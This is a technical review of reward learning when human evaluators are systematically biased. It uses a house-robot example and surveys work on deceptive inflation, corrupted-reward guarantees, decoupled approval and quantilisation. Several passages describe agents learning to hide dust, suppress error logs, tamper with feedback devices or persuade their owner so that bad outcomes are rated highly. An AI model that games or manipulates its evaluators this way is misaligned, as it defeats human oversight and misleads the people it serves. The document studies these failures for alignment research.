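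Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

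## How are systematic errors of human evaluators modelled?

Decoupled approval trains an agent to do whatever its evaluator approves of, even when the evaluator is mistaken. To predict the effect of these mistakes, researchers need a model of how people's answers relate to what they want. The commonly used model treats all mistakes as random.

### The standard choice model

Developers usually fit reward models to comparisons. They assume that a person who compares options A and B prefers A with probability

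P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, and a person who fits it is called *Boltzmann-rational*. The logistic function σ turns the difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistent the person is. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the better option when β is very high.

A house-robot owner who judges fairly might value cleaning at 1 and hiding dust at 0.2. With β = 1, the owner prefers cleaning with probability σ(0.8), or about 69%. The other 31% of answers are random errors, which become rarer as the reward gap widens. A learner can recover the gap from these frequencies, since log(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.8. With unlimited comparisons, it can recover every reward up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect the choice.

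A systematic error adds a bias term b, so the person judges by r + b. The owner in the running example overrates hidden dust by 1 and so prefers cleaning with probability σ(1 − 1.2) ≈ 0.45. The learner estimates the reward difference as log(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.2 and therefore ranks hiding dust above cleaning. In general, a reward model fitted to unlimited data learns r + b. More comparisons make the estimate more precise but do not remove the bias. The data also cannot reveal the bias, because an unbiased owner who valued hidden dust at 1.2 would give the same answers.

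In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study raters who favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. They measure this bias as the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. They prove that, if the raters fit the choice model, agreeing answers get a higher average learned reward exactly when this average is positive.

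The average log-odds can disagree with a simple count of votes. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons against nine out of ten correcting answers, but only 1% against the tenth, which is exceptionally good. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward.

One approach is to model how reliable each person is. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's answers are expected to match their true values. The simplest such adjustment would be a lower β for questions the annotator can't judge well. This suits accidental errors but can't correct for an owner who is wrong more often than right. With β = 0.5, the learner would infer a gap of −0.4 from the same 45% and rate hidden dust even higher. To correct the bias,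 a model has to include its direction, which requires some assumption about why the person errs.

### Judging by what is visible

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) derive the bias from missing information. The evaluator sees only part of what happened and assigns a probability to each course of events that could explain it. The evaluator then compares options by their expected return under these probabilities, with the usual logistic randomness. A learner that ignores the evaluator's partial view infers how good events look (G_obs) instead of how good they are (G), and the bias is the difference between the two.

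Lang and colleagues call the amount by which G_obs exceeds G the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error. They use these to define two failures, relative to a reference policy such as the truly best one:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better.
- It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is actually worse.

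Overjustification can be a problem even though the evaluator ends up better informed, because it takes time away from other work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

Their Theorem 4.5 concerns a policy that looks best but isn't. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best, it must show at least one of the two failures, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The reason is simple accounting:

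apparent return = true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return. Overestimation must therefore have gone up, or underestimation must have gone down.

Suppose the house robot's owner never looks under the rug. When the floor is tidy, the owner believes with probability p that the robot cleaned it, and so rates the day at 0.2 + 0.8p. At p = 0.9 the rating is 0.92, whether the robot cleaned or hid the dust. The robot can also film itself cleaning, which reduces the day's value by 0.05 but removes all doubt, so the owner rates the day at 0.95. Training then leads to overjustification, where the robot films itself cleaning even though cleaning without a film is worth more.

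A more trusting owner, with p = 0.99, rates any tidy floor at 0.992, so filming is no longer worthwhile. But the owner now rates cleaning and hiding dust equally. If hiding is slightly quicker and the owner likes speed, training favours hiding, which is deceptive inflation.

In the examples that Lang and colleagues analyse, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. If the user rarely suspects hidden errors, the assistant learns to suppress error messages. If the user distrusts a silent log too much, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the user would rather not read.

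An evaluator with a limited view can still be unbiased. If they knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its results, they would misjudge single runs but be right on average, so the policy's apparent return would equal its true return. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the evaluator's beliefs about it would have to change too.

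### Correcting for known beliefs

A learner that knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation may still be unable to recover the true return. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines the return only up to a constant and what they call the *ambiguity*, the set of changes to the return function that average out to zero under every belief the evaluator might hold. Such a change would not alter any of the evaluator's answers, so no amount of feedback can rule it out.

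In the example with suppressed errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The user's answers reveal only an average of the two values, so the learner might still assign a very high value to success with suppression. The example with long logs has no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues simulated two versions of each example. Standard learning failed to find the best policy in all four cases, and learning with the correct beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the theory did not determine the answer in that case.

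People are unlikely to hold probabilities for every possible course of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that they think in terms of features. To get the true value of an outcome, multiply the strength of each feature by how much the person likes that feature, then add up the results. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths they believe the features have.

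In one of their examples, an evaluator rates blocks of code on four features (security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity). One block is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. If no other block has a vulnerability, the ratings contain no information about how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and they fit a reward function that favours them. Adding a block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves this problem. The difference between the two blocks' ratings shows how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and the learner can then correct the rating of the first block.

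More generally, the feedback is sufficient if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believed they saw. In the robot example, the owner has to find dust under the rug at least once. The learner also has to know which days had hidden dust that the owner missed. This is a lot to ask, because the learner must know what the evaluator believed and also know more than the evaluator about what happened.

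Lang and Forré relax the second demand. A richer model can replace the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the richer model, the learner recovers the correct returns without knowing the true model. But the richer model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the learner may need more varied feedback.

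### Can a learner work out the bias for itself?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a learner cannot infer both people's values and their mistakes from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns reward functions into behaviour. All the person's biases and limitations are in the planner. The learner sees the resulting behaviour, p(R), perfectly and has to work out p and R. Any reward function is possible, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. An owner who approves of hidden dust could be any of these people:

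- someone who wants a clean floor and forgets to look under the rug
- someone who wants dust under the rug and judges perfectly
- someone who wants nothing and gives these ratings out of habit
- someone who hates dust under the rug and always approves of what they hate

Watching the owner in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the owner does next.

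The proof resembles the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupt rewards, which pairs every world with another that has the same observations but reversed rewards. Here, a person with reward function R is paired with one who has the reward function −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. The two reversals cancel, so both people behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann use the earlier theorem to show that, whatever a learner does, its regret is at least half of the maximum under some reward function consistent with the behaviour.

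In the earlier result, a designer can rule out the mirror world by assuming that corruption is rare. In the later one, the obvious assumption is that simpler explanations are more likely, but this does little to rule out a person's mirror image, because the two are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and reversing both the reward function and the planner adds very little to that length.

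The explanations in which the owner judges perfectly or acts out of habit are close to the simplest possible, since they need little more than a description of the behaviour. The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. The results about simplicity also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because in a sufficiently contrived one the sensible explanation could be the shortest.

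People nevertheless judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. A learner needs some too. One might be that an owner's opinion after lifting the rug counts for more than their opinion before. Another might be that the evaluator is wrong on only a small fraction of questions.

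### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

Any model of human error will be inaccurate, but some inaccuracies are harmless. For example, a learner that assumes the wrong β scales every difference in reward by the same factor, which leaves the order of the options unchanged.

Assuming the wrong type of error is more serious. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various irrationalities and compared learners that knew the irrationality with learners that always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationalities themselves. In one case, a short-sighted person on a grid walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a distant one, and the learner that assumed Boltzmann-rationality concluded that the distant reward could not be much better.

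Researchers disagree about whether a small inaccuracy in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove results in both directions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For tasks with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person departs from the model at exactly the actions that the learner recorded, so Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

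Their positive result adds a condition called strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model, so a better model of people gives a tighter limit on the error. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states that the person visits.

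Hong and colleagues tested this on grid tasks and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward shrank. This is encouraging, but the evidence is narrow because the learner had to infer only one number in each task, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward function that covers everything a language model might write can be wrong in many more ways.

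In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions by whether they rank policies in the same order. They prove that, by this measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward can guarantee a good inference if the behaviour changes even slightly.

When an owner is nearly indifferent, a tiny change in their choices can reverse the inferred reward. If the owner prefers cleaning to hiding dust 50.1% of the time, the inferred reward ranks cleaning first, and at 49.9% it ranks hiding dust first. The measure rescales all rewards to the same size, so it treats these two as complete opposites. How much this matters in practice depends on how consistent the owner is. A consistent owner is close to 50% only when the choice matters little, but a very erratic owner may be close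 to 50% even when it matters a lot.

Skalse and Abate prove that when a learner misjudges how much a person discounts future rewards, the resulting error can be large however small the mistake. This result doesn't depend on near-ties. The learner can't tell whether the person's reward function includes one of the self-cancelling bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless. A bonus that cancels under one discount factor leaves a remainder under another, and since the bonus can be any size, so can the remainder. Small mistakes about how the environment responds to actions can also cause large errors.

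Hong and colleagues consider the same mistake about discounting and find that the mistake's effect is at most proportional to its size. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds, and acknowledge that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their own negative results.

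Lang and colleagues have a similar positive result for beliefs. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred return. This bound loosens as the feedback gets closer to being ambiguous. Both positive results therefore apply only where the feedback would identify the reward if the model were right. They also provide little assurance about the robot's owner, whose bias is not small. The standard model predicts that the owner prefers cleaning 69% of the time, but the true figure is 45%.

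### Errors that raters share

The models discussed so far have one evaluator, but companies usually employ many. If the evaluators' errors were independent and averaged zero, pooling their answers would remove the errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider errors that share a cause in the evaluators' working conditions. They suggest that evaluators who are under strain or see a lot of distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

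In one model, a fraction f of the comparisons come from raters under strain, which shifts their probability of preferring one answer to another by δ. The overall probability shifts by fδ, however many raters there are. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, and the fitted gap in reward rises from 0 to about 0.12. This shift is small for a single pair, but it favours the same style of answer every time.

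Raters who share an employer and a workload may also make similar errors at the same time, which makes the shift harder to notice. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the number of effectively independent answers falls by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters who give one answer each provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of the overall preference rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, more than twice the shift of 3 points. Checking agreement between raters doesn't help, because raters with the same bias agree with one another.

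All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare model outputs, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no direct evidence that such raters undergo the shift. The evidence of strain comes mainly from related work, especially content moderation. They propose a hypothesis and ways to test it, such as checking whether preferences drift during a work session or after a run of distressing prompts.

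If the effect exists, it is closer to evaluator bias than to state-dependent corruption, because it depends on the type of answer and recurs for as long as the conditions last. But unlike the owner's blind spot about the rug, it might disappear if the same people rated the same answers after a rest.

### Two worlds with the same labels

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how much feedback a learner needs to overcome a systematic bias. The model has two possible worlds, + and −, which disagree about which option is better in a fraction α of cases, called "hard" cases. In these cases, the evaluator's label favours the truly better option with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. In all other cases, the two worlds have the same rewards and the labels are coin flips.

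Gaikwad proves that after n queries any learner still loses at least (γ/4) · exp(−nακ) in one of the worlds, where γ is the value at stake in the hard cases and κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε) measures how much each label from a hard case reveals about which world it comes from. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, a thousand queries reduce this minimum loss to less than 2% of its starting value. Gaikwad's remedy is an oracle that flags the hard cases, so that the learner can concentrate its queries there and follow the majority of the labels. By the paper's formula, about 3,000 queries would then reduce the expected loss to 5% of γ.

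But the labels don't actually differ between the two worlds. Suppose the hard cases are those that involve hidden dust, and ε is 0.1:

| | World + | World − |
|---|---|---|
| Truly better option | Hiding dust | Cleaning |
| Chance that the label favours the better option | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the label favours hiding dust | 60% | 60% |

The better option and the direction of the bias switch together, so the two changes cancel, as they do for Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image person. A learner therefore can't tell from any label which world it is in, and κ should be replaced by zero. Gaikwad's lower bound is still true but far too optimistic, because the learner must lose at least half of the value at stake in one of the worlds, however many queries it makes.

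The remedy fails for the same reason. Its proof relies on how often the labels favour the truly better option, which a learner can't measure without already knowing which option is better. The learner can only measure how often the labels favour hiding dust, which is 60% of the time in both worlds. If it follows the majority, it hides dust in both worlds and loses everything at stake in world −, even with perfect flags.

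The calculation would work if the labels favoured the better option 60% of the time in both worlds, because the evaluator would then be careless rather than biased, and the learner could average the errors away. With a biased evaluator, the flag would also have to show whether the labels in hard cases are usually right or usually wrong. Alternatively, one verified answer to a hard case would be enough, since the learner only has to distinguish two worlds.

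## Do the guarantees for state-dependent corruption hold when evaluators are biased?

The guarantees for corrupted rewards depend on assumptions about where errors occur. An owner who overrates hidden dust violates some of these assumptions but not others. The papers that prove the guarantees mostly don't work out the consequences, but their proofs are short enough to check which step of each fails when the evaluator is biased.

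### Bias as a corruption function

Suppose an evaluator gives each outcome s a score H(s). Setting C(s, x) = H(s) for every true reward x gives a corruption function that produces these scores. Everitt and colleagues note that a CRMDP could equally be defined by a true and an observed reward function, with C implied by the difference between them. The model therefore applies whether a sensor or a person caused the error. The owner's score of 1.2 for hidden dust is outside the permitted range of 0 to 1, but dividing all rewards by 2 brings it within range.

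The No Free Lunch theorem then applies with its proof unchanged, because the class it concerns contains every corruption function and therefore every possible evaluator, including one who rates everything backwards.

Theorem 16 requires only two rating errors, not an evaluator who rates everything backwards. In the six-room example, an owner who confuses room 1 with room 6 when giving ratings can make an ordinary or a Bayesian agent lose 5/6 per step. Both impossibility results therefore also apply to biased evaluators.

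This agrees with a remark by Everitt and colleagues that, in the basic model, "the source of the corruption is unimportant". Their statement that mistaken evaluations need different assumptions applies to decoupled feedback. The house robot shows why both statements are right. Here are the answers it gets in three places if the owner overrates hidden dust by 1 and a tampered device in the hall adds 5:

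| Where the robot asks | Answer about cleaning | Answer about hiding dust | Answer about tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Hall, with the tampered device | 6 | 6.2 | 5 |
| True reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

State-dependent corruption causes errors across a row of this table, while evaluator bias causes them down a column. An ordinary agent can't tell the two apart, but an agent with decoupled feedback can compare rows. The comparison reveals the device in the hall but not the error about hidden dust, because that error is in every row.

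### A unanimous vote for the wrong answer

Under Theorem 19, the robot can take a majority vote over places if few of them give false feedback. In the table, the vote gives 1 for cleaning, 1.2 for hiding dust and 0 for tampering. The vote completely removes the device's error but leaves the robot with the owner's opinion, so the robot maximises that by hiding dust.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's condition isn't met. For every outcome, the robot needs either a safe place to ask about it or answers from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that can be corrupt. A place is corrupt if any answer there is false. If the robot can ask about hidden dust in n places, it gets a false answer in all of them, so none is safe and q is at least n. It would need answers from more than 2n places but has only n. Theorem 20 guarantees that average regret falls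 to zero under the same condition, and in the example regret stays at 0.8 a day.

Careful evaluations in the lab don't help if the same biased owner gives them. The lab protects the feedback from faulty equipment, but it is a safe state only if the owner's evaluations there are correct, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations may contain systematic errors. If the owner has a fixed blind spot, the feedback is corrupted in the same way in every state, and no agent can distinguish this from no corruption.

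How much a vote helps depends on whether the errors have a common cause. Suppose the robot asks in five places whether an outcome is good or bad:

| Source of error | Votes for the right answer | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One corrupt place | 4 of 5 | Never |
| Each answer has an independent 30% chance of being wrong | 3.5 of 5 on average | 16% of the time |
| The evaluator misjudges this outcome | 0 of 5 | Always |

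If the errors were independent, asking in 25 places would reduce the 16% to under 2%. But suppose the evaluator misjudges 30% of all outcomes and gives the same wrong answer about them everywhere. The vote is then wrong 30% of the time, just like a single answer, however many places the robot asks in. A robot that treated agreement as a sign of reliability would trust a unanimous wrong answer more than a correct answer that won by four votes to one.

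Language models that supply their own rewards can run into the same problem. In some methods, a model answers a question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, every attempt that gives it is rewarded and every correct attempt is not, so the share of wrong rewards is the sum of these two groups' shares. For example, if 60% of attempts make the same mistake and 20% are correct, 80% of the rewards are wrong. If the shares are 90% and 5%, 95% of the rewards are wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) derives this formula and concludes that stronger agreement on a mistake makes the bias worse.

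Asking different people helps only if most of them are right about the outcome. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, simulated ten evaluators. Two reported the true reward with some noise, three were truthful in half of all situations and reversed the reward in the other half, and five gave nearly full marks to everything. A learner that used the median score, a standard protection against outliers, did worse than an unprotected one, and both kept losing true reward at a steady rate. In a simple average, the five generous evaluators do little harm because they add the same amount to every option. The average goes wrong in situations where the three who reverse the reward outnumber the two honest ones.

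Ghasemi and Crowley also argue that no way of combining the scores could solve the problem, because the honest minority and the biased majority might have swapped roles. Their proof as written has a gap, because it keeps the biased evaluators' scores the same in both of the worlds it compares. All the evaluators then agree in one world but not in the other, so a learner could tell the two apart.

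Evaluators' scores can't show a robot which evaluators are right if the scores would be the same either way. Suppose two evaluators prefer cleaning, eight prefer hiding dust, and either group could be right. If the robot loses 0.8 a day for choosing wrongly, and it hides dust with probability p, its average daily loss is 0.8p if cleaning is right and 0.8(1 − p) if hiding dust is right. At least one of these losses is 0.4 or more. To guarantee a smaller loss, the robot needs information beyond the scores, such as which group to believe about dust.

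### What decoupled approval maximises

Decoupled approval cancels an offset that is the same for every question. Uesato and colleagues assume that the evaluator is accurate, but their proof is easy to extend to one who isn't. Suppose the answer about action k in state s contains a bias b(s, k), so the agent receives δ(s, k) + b(s, k) + c(s′). With g(k) again standing for the score function, the expected update now has three parts:

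1. E[δ(s, k) · g(k)] is the ordinary policy gradient for accurate approval.
2. E[c(s′)] · E[g(k)] is zero, as before.
3. E[b(s, k) · g(k)] is new. Both factors depend on k, so the independent draws don't separate them. Writing out the average gives Σ π(k | s) · b(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s) = Σ b(s, k) · ∇π(k | s), which is the gradient of the policy's average bias.

The algorithm therefore maximises approval plus bias. Unless the bias is the same for every action in the state, it can change which action the algorithm chooses.

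The effect is visible in the first update of a house robot that starts with equal probabilities and uses decoupling. Tampering again adds 5 to whatever answer arrives that day:

| Action | Average answer, fair owner | Change in preference, fair owner | Average answer, biased owner | Change in preference, biased owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 2.67 | +0.20 | 2.67 | +0.09 |
| Hide dust | 1.87 | −0.07 | 2.87 | +0.16 |
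| Tamper | 1.67 | −0.13 | 1.67 | −0.24 |

The robot still learns not to tamper. Cleaning becomes slightly more likely at first, because the low answers about tampering pull down the average. Once the robot rarely tampers, it mostly chooses between cleaning, which gets answers of about 1, and hiding dust, which gets about 1.2, so it ends up hiding dust every day. Its true reward is then 0.2 a day. Without decoupling, it would tamper and earn 0, so decoupling helps, but the robot still misses most of the reward it could have earned.

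Proposition 7 still holds if δ represents whatever the evaluator approves of, including by mistake. The same is true of the Q-learning version, which learns to rank actions as the evaluator does. But the policy the evaluator approves of most is no longer guaranteed to be good.

Even the protection against tampering depends on the evaluator's judgement. The evaluator must not overrate tampering, though they don't have to recognise it as tampering. An owner who mistook tampering for useful maintenance and rated it at 1.3 would teach the robot to tamper, with or without decoupling.

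Evaluator bias is also harder to avoid than self-aggrandising actions, which do little harm if the agent rarely takes them. The owner is already wrong about hidden dust the first time the robot asks, even if the robot has never hidden any.

### Choosing at random when a whole class is misjudged

A quantilising agent uses ordinary rewards, and its guarantee requires only a limit q on the number of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues state that the method still applies when irrational people or mistaken evaluations cause the errors. If the owner misjudges at most q of the possible outcomes, the same regret bound holds in an easy environment.

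But q may be large, because a misjudgement covers every outcome of a certain kind, while a broken sensor may affect only one room. Suppose each state records whether there is dust under the rug, along with everything else about the house, so that half of all states contain hidden dust. If the owner misjudges all of them, the bound is 0.91. With three rugs, seven eighths of the states have dust under at least one, and the bound exceeds 0.99. Average regret can never exceed 1, so a bound this high guarantees almost nothing.

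The bound assumes that misjudged outcomes are worth nothing, so the robot can do better than the bound. If decoupled feedback has already dealt with tampering, a robot that picks at random between the options rated at least 1 has an even chance of settling on cleaning. Its expected reward is 0.6 a day, three times what it would get by maximising the owner's ratings.

Everitt and colleagues leave open what quantilisation could add to decoupled feedback. Their two theorems can be combined simply when a house has both faulty places and a biased owner. Suppose at most q places are corrupt for reasons other than the owner's bias, the robot has more than 2q places where it can ask about each outcome, and the owner misjudges at most m outcomes. A majority vote gives the robot the owner's opinion of each outcome, because all the uncorrupted places report the same opinion. The robot can then quantilise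 over these opinions, and the quantilisation bound holds with m in place of q.

Taylor's original version, which samples from what people would do, may suit evaluator bias better because its guarantee depends on how often people do what evaluators misjudge. Misjudged outcomes may be rare in practice even if they make up half of all possible outcomes. If people hide dust on one day in a hundred, an agent that samples from the top tenth of their behaviour hides it on at most one day in ten, however much the owner likes the result. Kosoy's delegating agent relies on a similar condition. Its guarantee seems to cover misjudged outcomes too if the advisor never causes them and some nearly optimal action also avoids them.

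### Biases without spikes

Mancuso and colleagues suggest that work on CRMDPs could help with rewards learned from people of limited rationality. Whether their own method of detecting corrupt states would help depends on the form of the bias.

The method needs a distance between states that is at least as large as the difference between their true rewards. Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than that distance. The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they conflict with others and marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until it reaches one that doesn't conflict with any unmarked state. The proof that this finds every corrupt state assumes that each corrupt state conflicts more with the clean states than any clean state conflicts with all other states.

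Suppose the robot can sweep any share x of the dust under the rug and clean up the rest. The true reward is 1 − 0.8x, and the owner overrates the result by x, so the observed reward is 1 + 0.2x. The distance between two states must be at least the difference in their true rewards, which is 0.8 between x = 0 and x = 1. The observed reward changes by only 0.2 over the same range, so no two states conflict and the algorithm marks none of them as corrupt, even though every state except x = 0 is.

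An isolated mistake would be easier to find. If the owner overrated only the state where all the dust was hidden, the observed reward would jump from 0.28 at x = 0.9 to 1.2 at x = 1, and the algorithm would mark the last state. Many human biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, presumably grow gradually, so they are more like the smooth case.

### How much harm can a small bias do?

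Some guarantees limit only the size of the errors, not their pattern. The easiest case is an owner who overrates everything by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged as long as the robot can't choose when the task ends. If it can, an extra point for every minute of work rewards it for prolonging the task.

If the bias varies, its spread limits the loss from a single choice. Suppose the agent picks â, the option with the highest score r + b, when a* is truly the best. Since â scores at least as high as a*, r(â) + b(â) ≥ r(a*) + b(a*), and therefore

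r(a*) − r(â) ≤ b(â) − b(a*)

The loss can't exceed the difference between the largest and the smallest bias. The owner's bias is 1 for hidden dust and 0 for everything else, so the limit is 1. The robot loses 0.8, which is within that limit.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a tighter bound that treats underestimates and overestimates differently. Scores that are too low do no harm if at least one nearly optimal option has an accurate score. But a single large overestimate can cause a large loss, because the agent looks for the highest score.

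A small average error therefore gives little assurance that an agent will choose well. If an owner judged a million outcomes and made a single mistake, overrating a worthless outcome by 2, the average error would be 0.000002. An agent that could reach every outcome would still choose the worthless one if nothing else scored above 1. A similar result holds for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on regret that grows with the reward model's largest error.

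If every reward is off by at most ε, the observed return of any policy differs from its true return by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The errors can make the best policy look worse by this amount and another policy look better by as much, so an agent that maximises observed return loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, compared with a best possible return of 100 if rewards are between 0 and 1.

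Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, prove related results for Q-learning when an attacker changes each reward by less than Δ:

- The learned values eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the correct ones. No tighter limit is possible.
- The agent still learns the best policy if Δ is below (1 − γ) times half the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best in any state.

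The attacker can adapt each change to what the agent has learned so far, so the results also cover a biased evaluator who doesn't adapt. Covering adaptive attacks makes the results strict. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.8 between cleaning and hiding dust, the second result holds only for errors below 0.004. If each day starts afresh, a fixed bias has to be a hundred times as large to change the robot's choice, underrating cleaning and overrating hidden dust by 0.4 each.

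Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption that errors are small because all their examples violate it. Some human errors violate it too. When a robot only appeared to grasp objects, evaluators mistook its failure for success. Such an error spans the whole reward scale, so the bound allows the agent to lose all the reward. The bounds are more useful for mild biases, such as a slight preference for longer answers, if developers know how mild they are.

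Developers also can't judge the size of a bias from people's choices alone. Suppose an owner with β = 1 should prefer one option 99.9% of the time but prefers it only 99% of the time. The learner then infers a reward gap of 4.6 instead of the true 6.9. Near 50%, the same shift of 0.9 percentage points changes the inferred gap by only about 0.04. Even the positive result of Hong and colleagues bounds the error in the inferred reward parameters but not the lost return, because the dynamics of some environments amplify small disagreements about reward.

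### When the agent changes the evaluator's judgement

An evaluator's bias can change, because an agent may deceive or influence the evaluator. When the personal assistant described by Uesato and colleagues shifts its user's preferences, the user's errors depend on what the assistant has done, as in state-dependent corruption. Those errors may also depend on what the user is judging, as in evaluator bias.

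If the agent only makes the evaluator more generous about everything, the change is an offset, and decoupled approval cancels it. It is harder to deal with an agent that changes the evaluator's view of one subject. Suppose the house robot's owner starts out fair and the robot can't tamper, but it can spend a day persuading the owner that hidden dust is harmless. The robot gets a reward of 0 that day, and from then on the owner rates hiding dust at 1.2, compared with 1 for cleaning. An ordinary agent's observed return is 1/(1 − γ) if it always cleans, and 1.2γ/(1 − γ) if it persuades the owner and then hides dust every day. Persuasion gives the higher return if γ is above 5/6.

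Decoupled approval removes this incentive because the robot learns the value of persuading only from the owner's answers about persuading, and a fair owner rates it at 0. But an untrained robot occasionally tries every action, including persuading. If the effect of persuasion is permanent, a single attempt makes a fair owner biased, and the robot then learns to hide dust.

An effect that wears off overnight is less serious. The average answer about hiding dust is then 0.2 plus the share of days on which the robot persuades the owner. Cleaning still scores higher unless that share exceeds 80%, and the share falls as the robot learns that persuading the owner brings no reward.

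The majority vote does not solve the problem either. As with a breakable feedback device, the model needs two versions of every place, one with a fair owner and one with a persuaded owner. For n places, that makes 2n states, n of them corrupt. Without a safe state, the robot would need answers about hidden dust from more than 2n states, but only 2n exist. The theorem also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other, but if persuasion is permanent, it can't return to the fair owner.

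Some influence on an evaluator is welcome. A robot that lifts the rug and shows the owner the dust also changes later ratings, but it brings them closer to the true reward. A ban on all influence would rule this out. In the formal models, helpful influence is clearly distinct from harmful influence because the true reward is fixed from the start. With real people, it may be unclear whether a change of mind is a mistake or a correction. Uesato and colleagues want their assistant to follow the user's current preferences with no incentive to influence them, which in effect favours the judgement the user had before the assistant intervened.

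### The results compared

A biased evaluator affects each result through the assumption in the middle column:

| Result | Assumption about errors | Verdict for a biased evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No Free Lunch theorem | Any corruption function is possible | Holds, because every bias corresponds to a corruption function |
| High regret in easy environments (Theorem 16) | Two corrupt states are enough | Holds, with two misjudged outcomes |
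| Majority vote and vanishing regret (Theorems 19 and 20) | A safe place exists, or only a minority of places give false feedback | Fails: the vote recovers the evaluator's opinion, mistakes included |
| Decoupled approval (Proposition 7) | The offset is the same for every question, and approval is accurate | Cancels the offset but maximises approval plus bias |
| Quantilisation (Theorem 23) | Few states are corrupt, and good states are common | Holds, but guarantees little if the misjudged class is large |
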